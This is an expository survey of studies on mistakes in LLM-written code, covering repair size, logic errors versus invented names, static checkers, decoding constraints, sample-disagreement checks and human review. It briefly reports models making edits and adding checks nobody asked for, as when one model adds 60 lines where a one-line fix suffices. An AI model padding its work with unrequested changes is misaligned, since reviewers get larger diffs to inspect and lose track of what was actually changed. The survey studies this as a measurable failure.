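Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, collected Python and Java programs from GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder that compiled but crashed or failed a test. They gave each one to ChatRepair, a tool that repeatedly shows a language model the failed tests and asks for a correction. They compared programs using Jaccard similarity, which divides what two programs have in common by everything that occurs in either. The repaired programs scored between 0.72 and 0.88 against the originals, while the reference solutions scored between 0.22 and 0.44. In 99% of cases, the repaired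 program was closer to the original than the reference solution was.

This strongly supports the objection to reference distance, at least for these two models. It doesn't show how small the repairs could have been, because ChatRepair stops at the first version that passes the tests, and models often change more than they need to.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this habit by planting bugs. They took correct solutions to 400 Python tasks, made one or two small changes that caused each to fail its tests, and asked models to fix them. Undoing the planted changes took a single token edit in half of the tasks and at most two in 92%. They then calculated how much each successful repair exceeded this known minimum:

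excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the corrupted program, G the original correct one and M the model's repair. The function d is the token edit distance between two programs divided by the number of tokens in the longer one. For example, if C is `return statistics.mean(values[:n])`, restoring `values[-n:]` takes 2 edits and gives a line of 12 tokens, so d(G, C) is 2/12. A model might instead write `return sum(values[-n:]) / n`, which is also correct but takes 7 edits. Its excess, d(M, C) − d(G, C), is 7/12 − 2/12, or about 0.42.

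Across the frontier models Zhu and colleagues tested, the average excess was 0.195. In one case a one-line change was enough, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines, and both versions passed the same five tests. Of the bug types they singled out, errors in the bounds of a slice, such as `values[:n]`, had the highest repair rate (87.4%) and the highest excess (0.353). The researchers suggest that such a bug makes the surrounding code look suspect, so the model adds checks that nobody asked for.

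Zhu and colleagues examined 100 successful repairs with a high excess. About 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess to 0.131 and slightly raised the share of successful repairs. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) discourages unnecessary edits during training by penalizing edits once a model's repairs are correct often enough. Anyone who uses a model to estimate repair size should at least ask it to preserve the original code where possible, and should still treat the result as an upper limit.

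### The number of places to change

Two repairs with the same number of edits can differ in how many places they affect, and code isn't a near miss if its repair is spread across many places. Suppose a project's readings arrive with the newest first. Every function that uses `values[-n:]` to get the newest readings is then wrong, and the repair changes a few characters in each one. Each edit is trivial, but missing one leaves a bug.

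Program repair researchers call a block of adjacent changed lines a hunk, and distinguish single-line, single-hunk and multi-hunk bugs. Wang and colleagues sorted the models' wrong programs into these categories. SantaCoder had the highest share of single-line errors, at 35%, so at least 65% of each model's wrong programs needed changes to more than one line. InCoder had the highest share of multi-hunk errors, at 41%. These shares are better evidence than the edit distances that many of these errors were substantial, because the researchers debugged each program to locate the error and followed the model's approach when they fixed it.

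Bugs that span several places in the code are hard for models to repair. In *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025), six models attempted 372 such bugs, and the best, o4-mini, failed on more than 70%. Five of the models together produced fixes that passed the tests for 116 bugs, or 31%. Newer models can probably repair more.

### When the whole approach is wrong

A minimal repair keeps the program's approach. If that approach can't work, the only fix is to write a different program. When ChatRepair hadn't fixed a program after 30 trials, Chen and colleagues used the reference solution. Those programs have no successful repair to compare with the reference, so the 99% figure can't cover them.

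A test suite can make a logic error look like a near miss. One HumanEval task asks whether a number is the product of three primes, and InCoder answered with `a < 100 and a % 3 == 0`, which only checks for multiples of three below 100. This code could pass any test suite if someone added an exception for each number it gets wrong. With few tests the patch would be short, but the program would still not check for primes. A small repair therefore indicates a near miss only if the repaired program also works on inputs the tests don't cover.

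Chen and colleagues judged the severity of each mistake separately, by comparing the program's approach with the task. A flawed algorithm takes broadly the right approach but fails on some inputs, a partial one lacks a significant part of what the user asked for, and a divergent one does something else. Severity varied a lot by type of mistake. Among mistakes in what a function returned, 96% involved a flawed algorithm and none a divergent one, whereas 71% of mistakes in mathematical knowledge involved a divergent one.

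A mathematical mistake can take only a small edit to fix. In one example, a model asked to calculate a standard deviation divided the sum of squares by `len(data)` instead of `len(data) - 1`. This is the same confusion as writing `pstdev` for `stdev`. The mistake changes the result for every list of readings that aren't all equal, and subtracting 1 from the divisor fixes it. Whether the model lacked any knowledge is debatable, because dividing by `len(data)` is correct for a whole population, and the task didn't specify whether to calculate the population or sample standard deviation.

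### The share of inputs affected

A natural measure of a logic error's effect is the share of inputs on which the output is wrong. The answer depends on which inputs count. Suppose `recent_mean` receives four readings, each of which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9. There are 10,000 possible lists, and the two logic errors give a wrong answer on the following shares of them:

| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
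|---|---|---|---|---|
| `statistics.median` | 0% | 0% | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| `values[:n]` | 90.0% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0% |

The share is 100% in every column for the three bad names. `median` is harmless for one or two readings, and `values[:n]` is harmless when n is the length of the list, because the first n readings are then also the last n.

If an error affects a share p of inputs, the probability that k randomly chosen tests all miss it is (1 − p)^k. At n = 3, two random tests would both miss the error in `median` less than 2% of the time. An error that affects one input in a thousand takes about 3,000 random tests to find with 95% probability.

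People who write tests often include unusual inputs such as zero or an empty list, which helps to expose rare errors. But they also choose convenient inputs, and a list of exactly n readings would never expose a mistaken `values[:n]`.

Wang and colleagues found 19 wrong solutions that passed every HumanEval test, although the tasks have 7.7 tests each on average. One of these programs, from GPT-3.5, converts a number to another base by dividing repeatedly while the number is greater than zero. For an input of 0, which no test used, the loop never runs, so the program returns an empty string instead of "0".

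The study also compared programs that failed every test with programs that failed only some. Most programs with an undefined name crashed and so failed every test. Of the programs with an error in an `if` statement, 82% failed only some tests, since such an error often affects only the inputs that meet one condition.

The share of wrong outputs doesn't indicate how much of the program needs repair. InCoder's check for multiples of three is unrelated to the task, but it gives the right answer for 66 of the numbers from 1 to 99. `values[:n]` is wrong far more often, but two token edits fix it.

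Studies that count only compilation and runtime errors leave out both programs. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), for example, covers 86,726 such errors from seven models in four programming languages, but no incorrect outputs. Such a count can show how often generated code fails to compile or crashes, but not how often it runs and produces the wrong result.

The way an error appears also predicts whether a model can repair it. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python tasks, showing them the error message after each failure. The models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which Python reports that a variable or function isn't defined, but only about 45% of the programs that ran and returned a wrong answer. One likely reason is that a name error's message contains the bad name, while a failed test only shows that the result is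 wrong. The programs that returned wrong answers may also have needed larger repairs, but Arimbur didn't measure repair size. The 77% figure also doesn't directly cover `statistics.maen`, because Python reports that mistake as an attribute error.

### Small changes that tests miss

Mutation testing uses deliberate errors to measure how good a set of tests is. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `<` to `<=`, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise, the mutant survives.

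For example, if the only test of `recent_mean` uses the readings 10, 20, 30, 40 and n = 2, it catches the `values[:n]` mutant but misses the `median` one. Both mutants are two single-character edits from the correct code, so edit distance can't predict which one a test will catch.

Some mutants that survive testing aren't errors. In a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one, changing `i < len(values)` to `i != len(values)` doesn't change where the loop ends, so no test can detect this equivalent mutant. The share of mutants that survive therefore includes both harmless changes and errors the tests missed, and someone has to examine the survivors to tell them apart.

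*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* gives a recent estimate of how often code still passes its tests after a small change, although the researchers were building repair tasks, not assessing tests. They changed one operator, name or number in each of several thousand short Python programs. When they chose the replacement at random from the same category, 355 of 3,568 changed programs (9.9%) still passed. When they chose a replacement to which a small language model assigned a high probability in that position, 439 of 3,200 (13.7%) did.

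Plausible changes survive slightly more often, as expected, because a random name is more likely to crash the program. The difference is only suggestive, though, because the two sets didn't change the same positions and the researchers discarded the survivors without checking how many were equivalent to the original code. They note that a plausible change of operator, such as `<` to `>`, can produce code that looks natural, so that a reader needs the task description to see that it is wrong.

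Even when a test does fail, a one-token error can be hard to locate. The researchers also tested three diffusion language models, which revise a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers changed single tokens in programs that the models had written correctly, and no model repaired more than 58% of the changed programs. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and weren't given the test results. Frontier models do much better when they are told that there is a bug. In its high-effort setting, for example, GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the bugs that Zhu and colleagues planted.

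### Misreading the task or missing a corner case

Logic errors can arise when the model misreads the task and writes a program that solves the wrong problem. They can also arise when the program solves the right problem but misses a corner case, an unusual input that needs separate treatment.

Using `values[:n]` is a misreading if the model interpreted the request as one for the first n readings. The program returns those correctly, but the user described a different task. GPT-3.5's base conversion does the right task and works for every positive number, but it fails at zero.

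If n is 0, the correct version of `recent_mean` returns the mean of all the readings, because in Python `values[-0:]` means the same as `values[0:]`, which selects the whole list. An error message would be more sensible. Whether this is a bug depends on whether anyone will ever call the function with n set to 0.

A practical way to tell the two apart is to run the program on a few ordinary inputs. A program that misreads the task usually gets these wrong, while one that misses a corner case gets them right. Fixing a missed corner case usually means adding a condition, while fixing a misreading can take anything from changing one token to rewriting the whole program.

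The boundary between a near miss and a logic error isn't always clear. One HumanEval task is to count the sentences that start with the word "I". GPT-4's code counted sentences that start with the letter, so it would include "It is raining". The model may have interpreted "word" as "letter", or interpreted the task correctly but failed to account for longer words that start with "I". Either way, adding a space after the "I" in the search string would exclude "It is raining".

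Chen and colleagues tried to identify the causes of their models' mistakes by experiment. For each mistake, they formed a hypothesis about the cause, changed the question to test it and asked the model again. If the new code passed all the tests, they accepted the hypothesis. They attributed 56.19% of cases to a misleading task description, 21.26% to poor examples in the question and 4.86% to missed edge cases.

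One task was to check whether two words have "the same characters". The model compared how often each letter occurred, so it treated the words as different if one had an extra "a". When the wording was changed to "the same set of unique characters", the model got it right. Calling this a misreading seems a little unfair, because the original wording allows both interpretations and the new wording adds information. A hypothesis about the error can also appear to be confirmed when any rewording would have produced a correct answer. Repeating each question with a neutral rewording would show how often that happens.

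Chen and colleagues' 4.86% is not directly comparable with the 15.3% that Tambon and colleagues found for missing corner cases, because it refers to why the code went wrong, while Tambon and colleagues labelled what was wrong with it. When Chen and colleagues classified the code itself, programs that lacked a necessary condition made up 14.24% of the mistakes. They attributed many of these mistakes to other causes, such as unclear questions or examples.

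### One-line bugs that models reproduce

Programmers have long made logic errors that take only a small change to fix, and models learn from their code. The dataset ManySStuBs4J is named after these "simple, stupid bugs", which are easy to fix once somebody has found them. It contains bugs from open-source Java projects that programmers fixed by changing a single statement. One of its categories is calling the wrong function with the correct arguments, as the running example does with `median`.

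Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, gave models the code preceding each of 16,899 simple bugs and had them continue it. The largest version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, reproduced the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times. For the other models, the ratio of bugs to fixes ranged from 1.3 to 2.1.

The test used only places where a programmer had already made an error, and 60% of Codex's continuations matched neither the error nor its correction, so the result doesn't mean that the models wrote twice as much wrong code as right code. When the researchers read a sample of the continuations that matched neither, about 90% were incorrect. The bugs that Codex reproduced had also taken people longer to fix, with a median of 265 commits (saved sets of changes) between the error and its correction, compared with 106 for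 bugs where Codex wrote the fix. The errors that a model is likely to write may be ones that people also tend to overlook.

Adding a comment to the prompt reduced Codex's ratio from 1.96 to 1.03. However, another model had written those comments from code that included the correct line, so they may have revealed it. With comments based on the buggy line, the ratio was about 1.6, still lower than without any comment.

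Later studies found the same tendency in newer models. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, another collection of Java bugs. On average, each model produced about 151 correct and 149 buggy completions. Of the buggy ones, 44.44% were identical to the historical bug, and for GPT-4o the share was 82.61%. They compared a single line with the known bug and fix instead of running the code, so they could have misjudged a correct line that was written differently.

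Memorization is one possible explanation, since both collections consist of public code. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model See, Model Do?* by returning to the 16,899 bugs with models whose training data is at least partly public. For each bug, they checked whether that data contained the buggy version, the fix or both. It contained neither in 67% of cases, only the fix in 14% and only the buggy version in 7%.

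The models still reproduced more bugs than fixes in every group. The tendency was strongest when only the bug had been in the training data, so memorization contributes. But memorization can't easily explain why the models also favoured bugs they hadn't seen. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these bugs look natural, because a programmer wrote them and they got past any tests and review. Their training-data check looked for exact matches, so it could also have missed slightly altered copies.

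They found a hint that the models had some information about which version was right. The lowest probability that the model gave to any token was higher in the fix than in the bug for 68% to 79% of pairs, even when only the bug had been in the training data. A buggy line may therefore contain one token to which the model gives an unusually low probability, although the model often writes the line anyway.

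All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 study used only models with up to 15 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often a current frontier model would reproduce such bugs. The models were also continuing unfinished code, whereas someone who asks a model to write or check a function gives it more information about what the code should do.

### What nearly right code is worth

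A program that fails its tests can still save a programmer work if it needs only a small fix. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 professional programmers to rate five early models' solutions to HumanEval tasks. In one example, adding a call to `abs`, which removes a minus sign, fixed code that had failed its tests.

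Of the 213 solutions that failed their tests, the programmers rated 90 (42%) as at least somewhat useful. Their usefulness ratings correlated strongly with how little effort they thought a repair would take (r = 0.94) and slightly less with how accurate they thought the code was (r = 0.87). Similarity to the reference solution correlated much more weakly with effort (r = 0.48), which fits other evidence that distance from the reference is a poor measure of repair size.

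The 42% probably overstates how often failed code is useful. Dibia and colleagues selected many tasks on which a model's code failed but closely resembled the reference. The programmers also only estimated how much effort a repair would take, and didn't make the repairs.

In a more recent comparison by Zhu and colleagues, three experienced developers looked at pairs of working repairs and chose the one that was easier to review. They preferred the repair with the lower excess in about 95% of the pairs on which they reached a decision. All of these repairs passed their tests, so the result doesn't change the 42% figure, but it suggests that token edits measure something programmers care about.

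The programmers in Dibia and colleagues' study saw the correct solution next to the model's code, which helps more with logic errors than with bad names. If the model writes `statistics.median` and the solution beside it uses `statistics.mean`, a programmer can quickly notice and fix the error. Without the solution, the programmer first has to suspect that the program is wrong, even though it runs and returns plausible numbers.

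## Which automatic checks catch which errors?

When a program runs and returns plausible numbers, people have no reason to suspect an error. An automatic check can flag one, but each kind of check tests the code against a different standard, such as the grammar of the language, a list of existing names or an expected result. It misses any error in code that meets its standard.

All five wrong versions of `recent_mean` pass the parser, which turns a program's text into a tree of its parts. The parser rejects only code that breaks the grammar, such as a line with a missing bracket. The next check looks up each name and compares types, the kinds of value that a function accepts and returns. A Rust or Java compiler does this for the whole program before anything runs. Python programmers can get a similar check from a separate tool, such as Mypy or Pyright. These tools rely on stubs, files that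 list a library's functions and the types of their inputs and results.

A type checker flags `maen`, `trailing_mean` and `math.mean` because the stubs for those modules contain no such functions. It accepts `median`, which takes and returns the same types as `mean`, and `values[:n]`, because a list of the first n readings has the same type as a list of the last n. Running the function once exposes these two errors only if somebody knows what the answer should be.

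| What the last line uses | Earliest check that catches it in Python | Earliest check in a compiled language |
|---|---|---|
| `statistics.maen`, `statistics.trailing_mean` or `math.mean` | type checker, or else the first run of the line | compiler |
| `statistics.median` | a test in which the last n readings have different mean and median | the same test |
| `values[:n]` | a test in which the first n and last n readings have different means | the same test |

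Without a type checker, a bad name in code that handles a rare failure, such as a lost connection to the sensor, can pass every test. But the type checker Mypy by default skips the body of any function without type annotations, so it would miss all three bad names in the unannotated `recent_mean`. Pyright checks unannotated functions too.

### Static analysis

Static analysis checks code without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested the static analysis tools Mypy and Pyright on programs that six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote for three collections of Python tasks that require libraries. They measured precision, the share of flagged programs that contained an error, and recall, the share of programs with errors that the tool flagged.

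They then read 600 of the failures they had classed as library hallucinations, 200 from each collection. For each one, they recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged it, whether the flag identified the actual fault, and whether any static method could plausibly have caught it. They used the share that could plausibly have been caught to estimate the most that static methods could detect.

| Task collection | Pyright's precision, all errors | Pyright's recall, all errors | Hallucinations flagged by either tool | Flagged for the right reason | Ceiling |
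|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 50–95% | 55–70% | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 39–76% | 22–82% | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 28–70% | 16–41% | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The ranges cover the six models. For the three larger models, about two-thirds of the BigCodeBench programs that Pyright flagged contained no error. Mypy did worse there, with a recall of 5% to 10%. This may be partly because Mypy skips functions without type annotations by default, if the researchers left that setting on.

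The four types of Python error that Miranda-Pena and colleagues count have many causes, and most of the failures weren't invented names, which a lookup should catch. Only 6% to 15% of the sampled failures, depending on the collection, came from a conflict with the library's definitions. The largest group, 34% to 57%, involved the flow of data or control through the program. For example, averaging one column of a table gives a different type of object from averaging two, and a later line may assume the wrong one. Other failures came from faulty tests or from tasks that didn't specify the form of the output. The seemingly low ceiling of 77% therefore depends more on how well a tool can follow types through Python than on whether it can catch a misspelling such as `maen`.

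Stubs also omit some requirements. NumPy's `random.choice` requires a one-dimensional list of options, but the stubs didn't specify the number of dimensions, so both tools accepted a call that passed a list of pairs.

A tool built to check library calls can do better. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that imports the installed library, records its functions and checks every call in the program's syntax tree against them. It replaces an unknown name with the closest real one by edit distance. In a test on 200 short Python snippets, 161 of which contained an error, it raised no false alarms, found 141 of the errors (87.6%) and repaired 124 (77.0%).

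The perfect precision rests on only 39 clean snippets, so the false-alarm rate on similar code could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers also chose the kinds of errors the tool targets, so the recall figure doesn't estimate how the tool would do on everyday code.

The tool's failed repairs show the danger of relying on spelling. It changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` in a program that needed `np.mean`, which left no invalid name for a later check to find.

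The tool has some rules that could catch logic errors. One looks for words that indicate the programmer's intention, such as "average", which calls for `np.mean`. Another compares file names with functions and objects, to catch code that passes a `.csv` file to `read_excel`, for example. A rule of the first kind could in principle catch a mistaken use of `median`. However, the snippets included only three such mismatches, and the tool detected one and repaired none.

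Methods of objects are harder to check than functions in modules, because the checker first has to work out the object's type. Suppose `readings` is a series from the data library pandas. The call `readings.rolling(3).avg()` fails because the object that `rolling` returns has a `mean` method but no `avg`. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) sorts hallucinated symbols into two tiers on this basis. An atomic hallucination is a class, constant or static method that the library doesn't contain, so a single lookup is enough to detect it. A scope-bound hallucination is a method that a particular object doesn't have, either because no class has it or because it belongs to a different class.

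To check a chain of calls, their tool determines the type of the first object and confirms that this type has the next method. It then repeats the step with the type that the method returns. The list of methods comes from Android's official documentation.

They tested the tool on 51 tasks in which two models had to replace outdated Android functions. The models produced 27 atomic hallucinations and 53 scope-bound ones, so a checker that only looked up isolated names would have missed most of them. The tool's precision was 100% for both models, and its recall was 73% for Qwen2.5 and 90% for Codestral. It missed arguments of the wrong type and methods that had a real method's name but an invented set of parameters. Codestral got 36 of the 51 tasks wrong, and 15 of those answers contained no invented symbol, so even a perfect version of the tool would have accepted them.

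### Blocking bad names during generation

A check can also act while the model is still writing. *PackMonitor* describes a tool that prevents a model from completing a nonexistent package name after `pip install`. The tool uses a list of 706,618 names on PyPI. It monitors the model's output and intervenes only when an install command appears. At each step, it then allows only tokens that can continue the partial name toward one on the list. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. The model can write a space or a line break only when the name is complete.

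In tests on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, between 3% and 8% of the recommended packages didn't exist. The tool reduced this share to zero for every model because it prevents them from writing package names that aren't on the list, but generating an answer took 7% to 28% longer. The models' HumanEval scores didn't change, but those tasks rarely call for an install command, so the tool would hardly have intervened.

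Blocking an invented package name doesn't give the model the right one. In one of the paper's examples, the model invents `google-protobuf` for a package actually called `protobuf`. Once it has written `google-`, it can only continue with a real package whose name starts that way, which rules out `protobuf`. With the tool, CodeLlama recommended 1,514 packages instead of 1,004, but the researchers only counted nonexistent packages and didn't check whether the additional ones suited the tasks.

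The tool also covers only install commands in chat answers and ignores import statements. The researchers didn't test it on `requirements.txt` files, which list the packages a project needs, on server setup scripts, or on agents that install packages themselves. The tool would let a slopsquatted name through once an attacker had registered it and the list had been updated. An old list would block that name, but also every legitimate new package. The method requires control over the model's token scores, which companies that sell access to a model seldom give their customers in full.

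Functions and parameters are harder to restrict this way, because no registry lists them all. Miranda-Pena and colleagues built a grammar of permitted library calls from the libraries' own documentation and applied it to three small models on the three task collections. The share of outputs with library errors fell in six of the nine combinations of model and collection and rose in the other three. The share that passed their tests fell in six of the nine. One reason is that the documentation has gaps, so the grammar can block valid code.

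In one case, the grammar stopped a model from passing a parameter called `use_line_collection` to a function in the plotting library Matplotlib. The model wrote valid parameters instead, but the plot was still wrong. Earlier versions of Matplotlib did have `use_line_collection`, so whether it counts as an invented name depends on the version.

### What compilers and crashes report

If a bad name does reach the compiler or the running program, it produces an error message that a model can use to try again. *Unreliable in Practice?* has the largest dataset of such messages. Its 86,726 errors come from faulty solutions that seven models wrote to 1,651 programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these programs, 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 crashed during testing. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors into classes. On 600 errors that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs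 exactly 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the stage.

With the standard prompt, the most common compilation errors were incompatible types (33% of the labels) and missing imports (30%). Undeclared variables, undeclared functions and nonexistent attributes, the categories closest to unresolved names, together made up 17%. The most common runtime error was reading beyond the end of a list or array (41%), followed by numbers too large for their type (20%) and wrong assumptions about the format of the input (17%).

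The types of compilation error depend heavily on the model. In C++, missing imports accounted for more than half of the compilation errors for six of the seven models. The newest model, GPT-oss-120b, made that error once. It had 102 compilation errors in C++, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had 2,486.

Six of the models received feedback after a failure and had up to two more attempts. The table shows what happened to five classes of compilation error.

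| Compilation error | All tests passed | Error disappeared, tests still failed | Error remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent attribute | 14.3% | 70.0% | 15.7% |
| Missing import | 12.4% | 68.0% | 19.6% |
| Undeclared function | 7.9% | 78.4% | 13.7% |
| Incompatible types | 7.8% | 58.5% | 33.7% |
| Undeclared variable | 5.3% | 71.0% | 23.6% |

Feedback removed most of the bad names but seldom produced a correct program. The researchers conclude that it reliably resolves missing imports, but it reliably removes only the error message. The middle column may include programs that crashed or had a new compilation error, so it isn't a count of logic errors. Runtime errors were more persistent. After feedback, about two-thirds of the programs that had them still crashed or no longer compiled, and fewer than one in ten passed every test.

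The study leaves out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because classifying them requires someone to work out what the program should have done. Its percentages therefore can't show whether bad names are more common than logic errors.

The omission also distorts comparisons between the remaining classes, because the same mistake can be counted in one language but not in another. When a calculation produces a number too large for its type, a Rust program built for debugging stops with an error, while a C, C++ or Java program usually continues with a wrong number. Rust accounts for 2,508 of the 2,935 overflow errors in the study, although the models surely made the same mistake in the other languages.

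Some of the crashes are logic errors that happened to produce an error message. One Java program crashed because it tried to read item `i-2` of an array when `i` was 1, and Java arrays have no item −1. In Python, item −1 is the last item of a list, so the same line would have run and returned the wrong value.

### Comparing several programs

A test needs an expected result, which somebody has to work out. A check can avoid this by having the model write several programs for the same task and comparing their results on the same inputs. If two programs return different results and only one result can be right, at least one program is wrong.

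Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this idea into a measure. A model's incoherence on a task, I, is the probability that two programs it writes independently give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. Its error, E, is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. They prove that

I ≤ 2E

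Whenever the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2E.

Suppose a model asked for `recent_mean` uses `mean` in 80% of its programs and `median` in the other 20%. With n = 3 and random whole-number readings from 0 to 9, the two functions give different results 87% of the time. The error is then 0.2 × 0.87, or about 17%. Two programs disagree if one uses `mean`, the other uses `median` and the results differ on that input, so the incoherence is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.87, or about 28%, which is below the limit of 35%. If the model used `median` every time, the error would rise to 87% and the incoherence would fall to zero.

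Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a tool ran them on 1,000 automatically generated inputs. Incoherence flagged 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a comparison with the reference solution revealed an error.

They describe this as finding two-thirds of the incorrect programs, but the figure is a share of tasks, not programs. A disagreement shows that at least one of the ten programs is wrong, but not which one. It can still be useful for deciding where a person should look.

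The method detects more errors when it compares more programs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate was 40% with two programs per task, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Testing on more inputs made little difference. A higher temperature also raised the rate, from 54% to 81% on the same tasks. That increase may not be entirely an improvement, because more random sampling can also add errors that appear in only one program, which are the easiest to detect by comparison.

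The method can't detect errors that every program shares. The model may have interpreted an ambiguous request the same way each time, or learned a wrong formula. On the MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval the figures were 5% and 11%. Valentin and colleagues didn't examine why the programs agreed on wrong answers, and some tasks may be ambiguous enough that the reference solution reflects only one of several reasonable readings.

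They also say that the method never raises a false alarm. This follows from the proof, but only if each input has a single correct output. If a user asks for "the standard deviation" without specifying which kind, a program that uses `stdev` and one that uses `pstdev` will disagree, although either could be acceptable. Rounding can also cause disagreements. For the readings 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, `statistics.mean` returns 0.2, while adding them up and dividing by 3 gives a result that differs in the last decimal place. A practical version of the method has to ignore these rounding differences.

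### The model's own uncertainty

Running ten programs takes time and money, so some researchers look for signs of error inside the model as it writes a single program. Klassert points out that the obvious sign, a low probability for the chosen token, is often a poor guide to whether code works, because a model can give wrong tokens a high probability.

Klassert instead trained small classifiers to predict from the hidden states of four open models whether a program would pass its tests. In the best setting, a collection of algorithmic problems, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it would score a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one 90% of the time. The classifiers generally performed worse on kinds of task they hadn't been trained on, especially ones resembling real software projects.

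The classifier did far worse at judging individual lines from a mixture of correct and incorrect programs than at judging whole programs. When a program was already known to be wrong and the classifier only had to rank its lines, the top three included a faulty one in 81% of cases at best.

These results don't show whether uncertainty catches wrong names better than logic errors, because a program that crashes on an invented function gets the same label as one that returns the wrong number. There are reasons to expect that it does. The error in `statistics.maen` is confined to one name, and only a few continuations would have been valid there. In a program's logic, a low probability often means only that there were several good ways to continue, such as using `statistics.mean` or `sum`.

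However, many of the hallucinated package names that Spracklen and colleagues retested came back in every rerun, and a measure based on the model's confidence would probably rate many of those as safe. Looking up a name also takes less work and is more accurate than estimating doubt about it. Uncertainty would add the most for logic errors, even if it turns out to be a weaker signal there.

### What agents fix before anyone looks

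Coding agents run many of these checks themselves and fix some errors before a person sees the code. A project's history normally doesn't show how many, since it records only the versions the agent commits. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, recovered some of the missing information from the session transcripts of a 21,000-line Python tool for which Claude wrote all the code and tests.

Leith searched the transcripts for cases where a test failed, the agent edited something and the test then passed. An AI model sorted these cases, and a person checked every one it labelled a defect. The cases needed sorting because the agent sometimes broke its own code on purpose to see whether the tests would fail.

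The agent wrote code 105 times, and in 15 of these (14.3%) it introduced an error that it fixed before committing. The tool's code was wrong in only four cases (3.8% of the 105). In eight others, the new test was faulty, and in the remaining three, the agent had changed the code correctly but had not updated an older test. Counting failed tests would therefore greatly overstate how often the agent got the tool's code wrong.

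The categories don't separate bad names from logic errors, although Leith defines the four errors in the tool's code as faults in its decoding logic. The agent may have caught bad names earlier by running a script instead of a test, and the search would have missed those. The results also come from a single project, and some of its transcripts had been deleted before Leith could save them.

Some errors got past the agent's tests. Excluding housekeeping such as documentation changes, between 10% and 14% of the commits responded to a problem discovered later, depending on which of two models classified them. Such problems sometimes surfaced because two independent parts of the tool decoded the same input differently, and incoherence relies on the same principle. The agent's tests have a weakness similar to that of the sampled programs, because an agent that has misunderstood the task can write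 the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test.

### Do logic errors dominate what remains?

Once a check has removed every name that doesn't resolve, any errors left are ones in which all the names resolve. The question is how many of these there are compared with the errors the checks remove.

In repair experiments by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, 23.2% of GPT-4's programs for DS-1000 failed to run and another 29.1% ran but failed their tests, so silent failures made up 56% of all failures. The researchers then gave the failing programs and Pyright's reports to another model, o3-mini. After this repair, 17.9% failed to run and 33.4% ran but failed their tests, which raised the share of silent failures to 65%. The share of correct programs rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%, so most of the programs that the repair got running were still wrong.

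That experiment used old models and a single attempt at repair. An agent that can keep running its code should remove nearly all the crashes that its tests can trigger, which would raise the share of silent failures further. It should also remove some of the logic errors, so the number of silent failures need not rise with their share.

Some bad names will still go undetected. A name may be in code that no test runs, or it may belong to a package that an attacker has registered, in which case every lookup accepts it. It may also be inside a string, such as a column heading in a data file. Python treats `row.get("temprature")` as a valid request for a column with that spelling, and a type checker generally has no list of the file's headings. If the real column is called `temperature`, the program doesn't crash at that line but continues with an empty value, so the misspelling behaves like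 a logic error.

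## How do the different errors affect human reviewers?

Errors that get past the automatic checks reach a person, if anyone reads the code. In many software projects, a programmer submits changes as a pull request, and a colleague reads and comments on them before they become part of the project. The reviewer sees the changed lines, a short description and perhaps some test results, but may never run the code.

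Willison considers invented names the least harmful errors because running the code exposes them. In prose, by contrast, he says only a careful fact-check catches an invented claim. He worries about mistakes that no compiler or interpreter reports. In the running example, these are `median` and `values[:n]`.

### When running the code isn't enough

The argument assumes that somebody runs the line with the bad name. Here is a version of the function with an extra branch:

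```python
def recent_mean(values, n):
    if len(values) < n:
        return statistics.trailing_mean(values, n)
    return statistics.mean(values[-n:])
```

The code works with n or more readings but crashes with fewer, for example just after the sensor restarts. Willison writes that he has regretted almost every time he assumed code worked without running it, and one of his examples is a condition that rarely occurs. Following his advice to run everything would test this branch, but the error in it is not obvious.

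A program can also hide the crash:

```python
try:
    average = recent_mean(readings, 3)
except Exception:
    average = None
```

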